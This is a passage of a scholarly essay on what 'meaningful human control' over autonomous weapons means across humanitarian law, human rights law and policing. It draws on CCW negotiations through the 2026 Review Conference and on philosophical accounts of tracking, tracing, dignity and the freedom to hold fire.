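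Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the CCW in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The governing law stays the same across these contexts, because the people who use these weapons must follow the law of war along with treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it would not apply to a city police force that bought an armed robot.

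The CCW's December 2025 draft combined the two approaches: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with "international law, in particular IHL". The term "context-appropriate" means that the control required varies with context. Because the purpose of that control is legal compliance, it also varies with the law that applies, much as in Chengeta's proposal.

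| Formula | Where it appears | Does it vary by context? | Which law does it refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Statements by campaigners, the ICRC and many states | Not in the words themselves | None |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | US Department of Defense policy since 2012 | Yes, through "appropriate" | The law of war |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | CCW draft of December 2025 | Yes, expressly | International law, in particular humanitarian law |
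| "Control and human judgment" | CCW experts' report of September 2026 | Not in the phrase itself, though drafts that week listed the operational context as a factor | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| "The role of humans in the use of force" | General Assembly resolution of December 2023 | Left open | The UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law |

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

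Delegates spent much of their last week on the change in word order from "human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" in the September report. "Human" applies to both nouns in the first phrase but only to "judgment" in the second.

Israel supported the change because the old order made it easy to infer a duty of continuing human control while the weapon operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of how states control their forces. Pakistan replied that if "control" stood alone, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. That reading was plausible, since Finland's delegate said in the same session that the "self-control of the system" could abort an attack after people no longer could.

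Belgium pointed out that "human judgment and control" was itself a concession by states that had first asked for "meaningful human control". UNODA's programme for that day included a discussion of the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

The dispute over wording reflected a familiar legal disagreement about whether people may make every judgement before activating a weapon. One draft sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it would be lawful. Pakistan objected that a state could satisfy this with a good-faith forecast even if it could do little to restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Norway thought a judgement before activation would sometimes be enough, but not when the duty of constant care required people to reassess.

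Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore called this impossible for air defences that have seconds to react, and Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the proposal required only that whenever the law calls for a judgement, somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment, which does not mean constant control. On this reading, the Irish proposal is compatible with a fast interceptor, because the law may require no further judgement during a twenty-second flight.

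Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, though the details would vary from case to case. Australia could not accept a text that required them in all circumstances. The United States regarded three as always necessary in attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. In its view, measures for intervening during the operation would depend on whether they were feasible.

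All these delegations were discussing the same body of law, but Britain and Pakistan had different views of what "control" refers to in an ordinary attack. Much of the variation in the term's meaning therefore cannot come from differences between legal frameworks.

### The General Assembly's resolutions

The UN General Assembly can address the use of force both within and outside armed conflict. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law all apply to them. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the challenges these weapons raise and on "the role of humans in the use of force", a phrase that covers police shootings as well as air strikes.

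In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York, which were open to states outside the CCW. In 2025 it urged the CCW's members to complete their elements with a view to future negotiations. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against the 2025 resolution.

These resolutions are recommendations, and none of them defines human control. They list the relevant bodies of law without specifying whether control means the same thing under each. But they make it harder to argue that the subject falls under humanitarian law alone, since large majorities have voted for texts that also refer to other bodies of law.

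### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the conference was the obvious place to start negotiating one. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria had warned during the preparations that more discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the outstanding issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

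The conference was due to end on 20 November and ran into the next day. JURIST reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the 128 members from agreeing to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol.

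The members instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which only allowed the experts to formulate elements of an instrument, but it does not commit members to a treaty. Stop Killer Robots criticised it for delaying a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

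Supporters of a treaty now cite the figure in a Stop Killer Robots headline from the middle of the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a treaty. The number shows broad political support, but under the consensus rule a few objecting states can still block an agreement.

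On 18 November, during the talks, the ICRC urged states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force" in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Six days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put "the conduct of hostilities" beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Only the earlier wording includes policing. The difference probably reflects the audience, since the Security Council was debating peace and security, but it shows how easily what is to be controlled can change between two statements by one organisation.

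### What the experts inherit

The new mandate leaves the drafters with a phrase, "control and human judgment", that states accept but interpret differently. Australia, like Türkiye, denies that it creates any obligation beyond existing humanitarian law, and regards it as a means of complying with that law. If they are right, a weapon that produced lawful results with hardly any human involvement would satisfy the text. Belgium insisted that control must not become a merely technical function detached from meaningful human judgement, so it would object to such a weapon.

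States have not decided between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework, and the choice also affects what "control" means. A binding protocol would give states a reason to agree on what control requires, because each could accuse the others of breaking it. A non-binding framework would leave each state to interpret the term in its own weapon reviews, and Austria has warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

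States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia says that taking the issue to another forum would be counterproductive, and a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they did not join. But the states negotiating it could choose its scope and include police and border guards from the start. There might then be two texts on human control, one covering attacks in armed conflict and another covering every use of force. A state that joined both would have to work out whether "control" meant the same thing in each.

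## The argument that one core idea runs through every framework

A state that had joined one treaty on attacks in armed conflict and another on every use of force could argue that both required the same control. All the law on force tells people what they must and must not do, and nobody can follow such rules without some command of what happens when they use a weapon. The argument has four steps:

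1. Every framework addresses its duties to human beings.
2. People can perform those duties only by judging the circumstances.
3. To judge, and to act on the judgement, they need knowledge, time and the power to act.
4. Every framework therefore presupposes the same kind of human control, and only the judgements differ.

Brehm comes close to this argument when she writes that people can comply with the law only if they keep some agency when they use force.

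### Whether the premises hold

The duties fall fairly clearly on people. Brehm cites the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, under which the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons" and none on weapons. Human rights treaties and the UN Charter bind states, but states can act only through people. Lawmakers could change this by giving machines legal status, and a 2016 draft report for the European Parliament suggested this for the most sophisticated robots. Brehm rejects the idea because a weapon is an object that people made for a purpose, and it cannot answer for the harm it does.

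But a person may sometimes use help to perform a duty. A taxpayer must declare her income correctly, but she may let software do the sums. An army might say that its commanders fulfil their duty to spare civilians by using a machine that recognises civilians well. Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, cites a reply from the philosopher Peter Asaro. Asaro argues that people may use lethal force only after deliberating, so they cannot give a machine the power to kill without deliberation, because they do not have that power themselves. This reply works only for someone who already accepts that the law requires deliberation, which the army would deny.

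Distinction, proportionality and absolute necessity require considerable judgement, but some rules, such as the ban on poisoned weapons, require almost none. The law on resort to force fits the argument worst because, in Katie Johnston's view, how a state reaches its decision does not matter under that law. The argument is therefore easier to defend as a claim about war and policing than about every framework.

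The easiest premise to defend is that control requires knowledge, time and power. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and shoots during a lull, with a novice who may want to hit the bullseye just as much but does not know how. Devitt adds that control weakens as more time passes between a decision and its effects, and as more can go wrong in between. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that merely putting an operator in a military "kill chain" is too loose a requirement, because operators often have incomplete information and little time, and tend to accept what the machine proposes.

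To show that war and policing share a requirement of control, defenders of this argument need a fuller account of what that control is. Anyone who files a tax return also needs knowledge, time and the power to act, so the argument may only describe what it takes to perform any duty. A law can also presuppose something without requiring it. For example, traffic law always presupposed drivers who could see the road, but legislatures still had to write eyesight rules for driving licences.

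### Capacity to comply

Brehm offers one such account. For her, meaningful human control seems to mean that the people who use a weapon have "the opportunity and capacity to assess compliance with applicable legal norms". They must also be able to take the steps those norms require to prevent and remedy harm. This resembles Chengeta's standard in that the applicable law determines what people must be able to do.

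The account holds in both war and policing, because each body of law specifies its own duties. Brehm also finds that both bodies of law already refer to control. Humanitarian law requires users to keep a weapon's harmful effects under their control in space and time. The European Court of Human Rights, in a 2009 judgment concerning Azerbaijan, expected state agents to "place the flow of events under their control". But the first requirement is about a weapon's effects, and the second is about the whole situation. Police who have surrounded a house control events there whatever weapons they carry. A gunner may know exactly where a shell's fragments will land and still have no influence over anything else in the town.

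### Human responsibility

Heyns describes meaningful human control as the "flipside of the coin of accountability". On this view, people have enough control over force if someone can properly be held accountable for it. Someone must be accountable in both war and policing, because a state can violate the right to life by failing to hold anyone to account for a death, and humanitarian law provides for the punishment of war crimes.

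As a definition, this is close to circular, because Heyns also regards control as a precondition for responsibility. To decide whether an operator was responsible, a court would first have to ask whether she was in control, and to apply the definition it would have to ask again whether she was responsible.

"Responsible" also means different things in different courts, since a human rights court can hold a state responsible for a shooting without identifying a guilty officer. The evidence a police force leaves could therefore support a finding against the state without being enough to convict anyone.

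Heyns also argues for a broader kind of responsibility, in which somebody bears the moral burden of a killing even when it is lawful, as soldiers have traditionally done. This idea applies equally to soldiers and police marksmen, but courts do not measure that burden.

### Responding to reasons and tracing to a person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors when he knows he should go out and help someone does not meet the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but does not meet the second condition, because the reasons are another person's.

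Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and the machine together as one decision-making process and set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. For example, when a weapon strikes a building with no children inside, the system meets the condition only if it would have detected children and held fire had they been there.

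Good test results do not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A targeting program that learned a similar shortcut might recognise enemy vehicles in every trial and fail when the season changed.

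Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver too drunk to steer is still to blame for a crash, because the blame traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which tracing fails although nobody means any harm. The programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so it is outside meaningful human control. The example would work the same way with police chiefs in place of the commanders.

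Both conditions can apply in war and in policing with the same meaning, but the relevant reasons differ, which is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call control "context- and norm-dependent". A driverless car has to respond to traffic rules but not to the laws of armed conflict. A drone that hunts tanks would have to respond to whether an object is a tank and whether civilians are nearby, and a police gun would have to respond to whether a suspect is about to kill someone.

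Neither condition requires anyone to decide at the moment force is used. The system may track the reasons of its designers, or even of legislators. The armed robot in the school corridor could satisfy both conditions and still fail Brehm's standard for policing, provided it reliably recognised gunmen about to fire and a police chief understood it thoroughly and answered for it. The account therefore covers both war and policing partly by leaving out what some human rights lawyers consider essential to policing.

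Much also depends on what "relevant" means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who gains an advantage by using a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. A human rights lawyer might answer that the lives of the people in the area are also relevant reasons, and that the weapon does not respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the tracking condition and still dispute whose reasons count.

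### Dignity

Heyns separates two questions about autonomous weapons, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" The first is whether machines can comply with the targeting rules at least as well as people. Any objection on that ground disappears if machines come to outperform soldiers. The second is whether machines should hold the power of life and death at all, which better targeting does not settle.

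Heyns argues for a negative answer because a decision to kill needs someone to consider whether force is really necessary in the particular case. He also argues that a person selected by an algorithm becomes an object to destroy, with nobody to appeal to for mercy. He compares this with mandatory death sentences, which many regard as a violation of the right to life. Under such sentences, a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and no judge may consider whether a particular defendant should.

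According to Heyns, dignity underlies both humanitarian and human rights law, but treaties protect it unevenly. The 1977 Protocol prohibits outrages upon personal dignity, and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their dignity. The European Convention on Human Rights lists no such right.

Heyns thinks that in war, the deliberation dignity requires must occur somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every release of force. He imagines an enemy commander in a building with civilians. An army might lawfully bomb the building, but it might instead send in a weapon that finds and kills only the commander. Heyns thinks this attack could be under meaningful human control, because a person identified the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after its release.

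Conventional artillery is a problem for the appeal to mercy. A soldier killed by a shell fired from 20 kilometres away could not have pleaded with anyone either. Heyns concedes that there is often no real chance of mercy in modern war, but says that until now people could at least hope for it. That distinction is weak when the gunner never sees the target. A better one is that with artillery, somebody considered the target before ordering the gunner to fire, so the argument seems to depend more on the demand for deliberation than on the hope of mercy.

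Heyns also accepts that banning fully autonomous weapons might lead to more deaths, and compares this with the ban on torture, which holds even where torture might save people. The comparison is imperfect because refusing to torture a prisoner keeps a state from doing harm itself, but a state that refuses a more accurate weapon may still attack with a less accurate one and kill civilians it could have spared.

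### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky start from the premise, which they consider uncontested, that humanitarian law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. They take an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have fired but did not. Devitt recounts a more recent case from Paul Scharre, who served in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The team did not target her, though an autonomous weapon might lawfully have done so.

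Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect more than compassion, since soldiers can also be angry and cruel. They value the choice of whether to fire in itself. As long as a person can decline to fire, for whatever reason, neither the attacker nor the target has to treat the outcome as fixed. A machine built to attack whenever the law allows would remove that possibility. It could also make war more destructive, because armies would use all the force the law permits against every lawful target at all times.

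Policing leaves much less room for this freedom, because human rights law seldom permits unnecessary force. When an officer may lawfully shoot a gunman, holding fire might mean leaving a victim to die. The officer is mainly free to accept a greater risk to herself. The law on resort to force leaves more room for this freedom, because the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence but imposes no duty to use it. A government may therefore leave an attack unanswered.

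This seems awkward for Shany and Shereshevsky, who consider human rights law the firmer legal basis for requiring human control. The two positions are compatible if human rights law, which protects dignity and personal autonomy, explains why the choice to hold fire deserves protection, and humanitarian law gives soldiers that choice by letting them kill far more often than they need to. But on this reading, the freedom to hold fire is a reason for human control in war that barely applies to policing.

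Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced the harm of war, that might outweigh the value of choice. They also concede that engineers might build weapons that imitate human restraint, for instance by sparing soldiers who are bathing, but they reply that such mercy would still be programmed.

A further difficulty is that soldiers act under orders. Shany and Shereshevsky place the choice to use force with the soldier "and others in the chain of command". But a commander who decides to launch a drone has also made that choice and could have chosen otherwise. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore have to explain why the choice must stay open after launch. Their reason is that the person under threat should be able to hope, until the weapon strikes, that someone will relent.

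### Objections to a shared core

Critics can object that any core shared by war and policing will be too thin to decide cases. People may agree that a crew needs knowledge, time and power but disagree about whether the crew of a Harpy drone has enough of them. A richer account may not help. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that a system cannot always track the balance of reasons, because sometimes the reasons do not favour any option. For example, a commander could have two lawful plans of attack, one riskier for her own troops and the other for nearby farmers, and find that neither is better and that they are not equally good either. Kozlovski examines three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track and finds that none deals adequately with such cases.

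The term "meaningful human control" has also become popular in medicine, but its use there gives little support to the idea of a shared core. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review, found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential, although 17 of the works it covered mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking.

Even a thin core idea can rule out some arrangements. Under any of these laws, someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is not in control, and neither is a force in which nobody both understands the weapon and answers for it. Cases where reasons don't settle which option to choose may even support human control. Kozlovski describes the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people in such cases can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason to take it. If Chang is right, a commander choosing between two lawful plans can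 make a commitment that a better calculation could not replace. Kozlovski does not endorse this as a solution and leaves the problem to future research.

Another objection is that a requirement of control merely repeats the duty to obey the law. Australia and Türkiye take a similar view of the CCW experts' text. But people can have control and still break the law, as when an officer commits a crime by knowingly shelling a hospital. A duty to keep control would also let a government reject a weapon before it had harmed anyone.

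The critic can then object that this separate duty either follows from existing law and adds nothing, or does not follow from it and has to be created by states. But a duty that follows from existing law can still be useful. Drivers who must not endanger others already have reason to maintain their brakes, but a specific rule on brakes makes clear what they must do and lets inspectors check it. The second part of the objection is harder to answer, at least for those who want control to include more than compliance requires, such as the freedom to hold fire.

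Sorting requirements of control by legal framework may also be a mistake, because they vary so much within each one. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded model, for example, a person may merely supervise a ship's gun but must choose each target when a weapon is used over a town. The operator of a drone above a crowded street may need nearly the same things as a police marksman at a siege: a close view, a decision at the last moment and a way to stop. The drone operator has more in common with the marksman than with the officer watching the ship's gun. This supports the idea that one kind of control varies with the circumstances. It also means the argument's conclusion needs correcting, because the amount of knowledge, time and power differs as well as the judgement.

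At least one human rights body has nevertheless distinguished between the frameworks. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2015 comment on the right to life by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Under the comment, police officers must remain "personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force", while in armed conflict any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be "subject to meaningful human control". The Commission may have meant these as stricter and looser versions of one requirement, or it may have reserved the phrase "meaningful human control" for armed conflict. Two UN special rapporteurs used the phrase in an early 2016 report on the policing of assemblies, which counts against the second reading. The evidence is slight, however, because one of the rapporteurs, Heyns, had also helped draft the Commission's comment.

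Defenders of dignity object that if dignity requires human deliberation before a state kills, no body of law may accept less, so the applicable law cannot determine how much control is enough. But a universal minimum is compatible with a single meaning, just as building rules can require an emergency exit everywhere and more exits in hospitals without changing what "exit" means. Scholars do not agree on the minimum, however. A missile that nobody can recall could satisfy Heyns if a commander has carefully considered the target, but it would not satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, who define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene at some point during the engagement.

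Force can also violate dignity when it is under complete human control. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister authorise shooting down a hijacked airliner, partly because this would violate the dignity of the people on board. Heyns cites the ruling as an objection to deciding on deaths in advance, but under that law a minister would have considered the particular aircraft before anyone fired. Dignity therefore covers more than control, and appealing to it does not by itself show what control means.

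A last, political objection comes from Williams (2021), who argues in *Locating LAWS* that the debate rests on a particular idea of the "meaningful human", modelled on a rational, rights-holding Western man. On this view, nobody can say what control is for without assuming something about what a human life is. The people most likely to live under autonomous weapons, in some of the world's poorest and least secure places, have had almost no part in forming those assumptions. A common core might then be no more than an agreement among those who took part in the debate.

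The African Commission's comment partly answers Williams's criticism. According to Heyns, the Commission based its broad understanding of the right to life on communal values, under which the worth of one person's life is tied to that of others. It came to demand human control without starting from the isolated individual whom Williams criticises. But the Commission is a body of legal experts, and villagers who have lived under drones might care less about who decides than about whether anyone warns them or explains a death. Williams proposes doing research with such communities and does not predict what they would say.

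### The three tests applied

The blank, dispute and carry-over tests give different results for the different candidates. The table treats tracking and tracing separately because they behave differently.

| Candidate for the core | Blank test: does one definition fit both laws? | Dispute test: do lawyers still disagree once each names the law? | Carry-over test: does approval under one law count under the other? |
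|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to comply | Yes, but with little content of its own | Mostly not | No |
| Human responsibility | Only if "responsible" covers both personal guilt and state responsibility | Partly | From criminal guilt to state responsibility, but not back |
| Tracking | Yes, once the law supplies the relevant reasons | Mostly not | No |
| Tracing | Yes | Yes | Largely, in both directions |
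| Dignity, as human deliberation | Yes, with no blank to fill | Yes | From policing to war |
| Freedom to hold fire | Yes, though it has little to protect in policing | Yes | From policing to war |

Suppose two lawyers disagree about whether an autonomous gun guarding a depot is under control. The military lawyer says it is, because the crew checked that only enemy troops could approach. The police lawyer says it is not, because nobody could tell whether an intruder threatened anyone. If control means the capacity to comply with the relevant law, both can be right once each says which law they mean. But saying which law they mean would not settle an argument about whether anyone in charge understood what the gun would do, so in that argument they are disagreeing about the same thing.

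Capacity to comply fails the carry-over test because the two laws require different knowledge. A perfect view of a suspect's hands does not help an operator judge whether destroying a radar is worth the risk to a village, and an air commander who can make that judgment may know nothing about the suspect. Freedom to hold fire does better on the test, because an arrangement that lets a police officer decline each shot would give a soldier the same freedom, even though the soldier would have many more lawful occasions to use it.

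No candidate for the core idea combines the most constant meaning with the strongest legal support. Dignity and the freedom to hold fire mean much the same in war and policing, but the claim that they require human control rests mainly on scholarship and non-binding comments. Capacity to comply follows most directly from existing duties, but it is constant only as a general requirement whose content depends on the law being applied. Tracing has some constancy and some legal support. A person can understand a weapon and accept responsibility for it under either law, and states already have duties to review new weapons and train the police who carry them, although no treaty states the tracing condition as the philosophers do.
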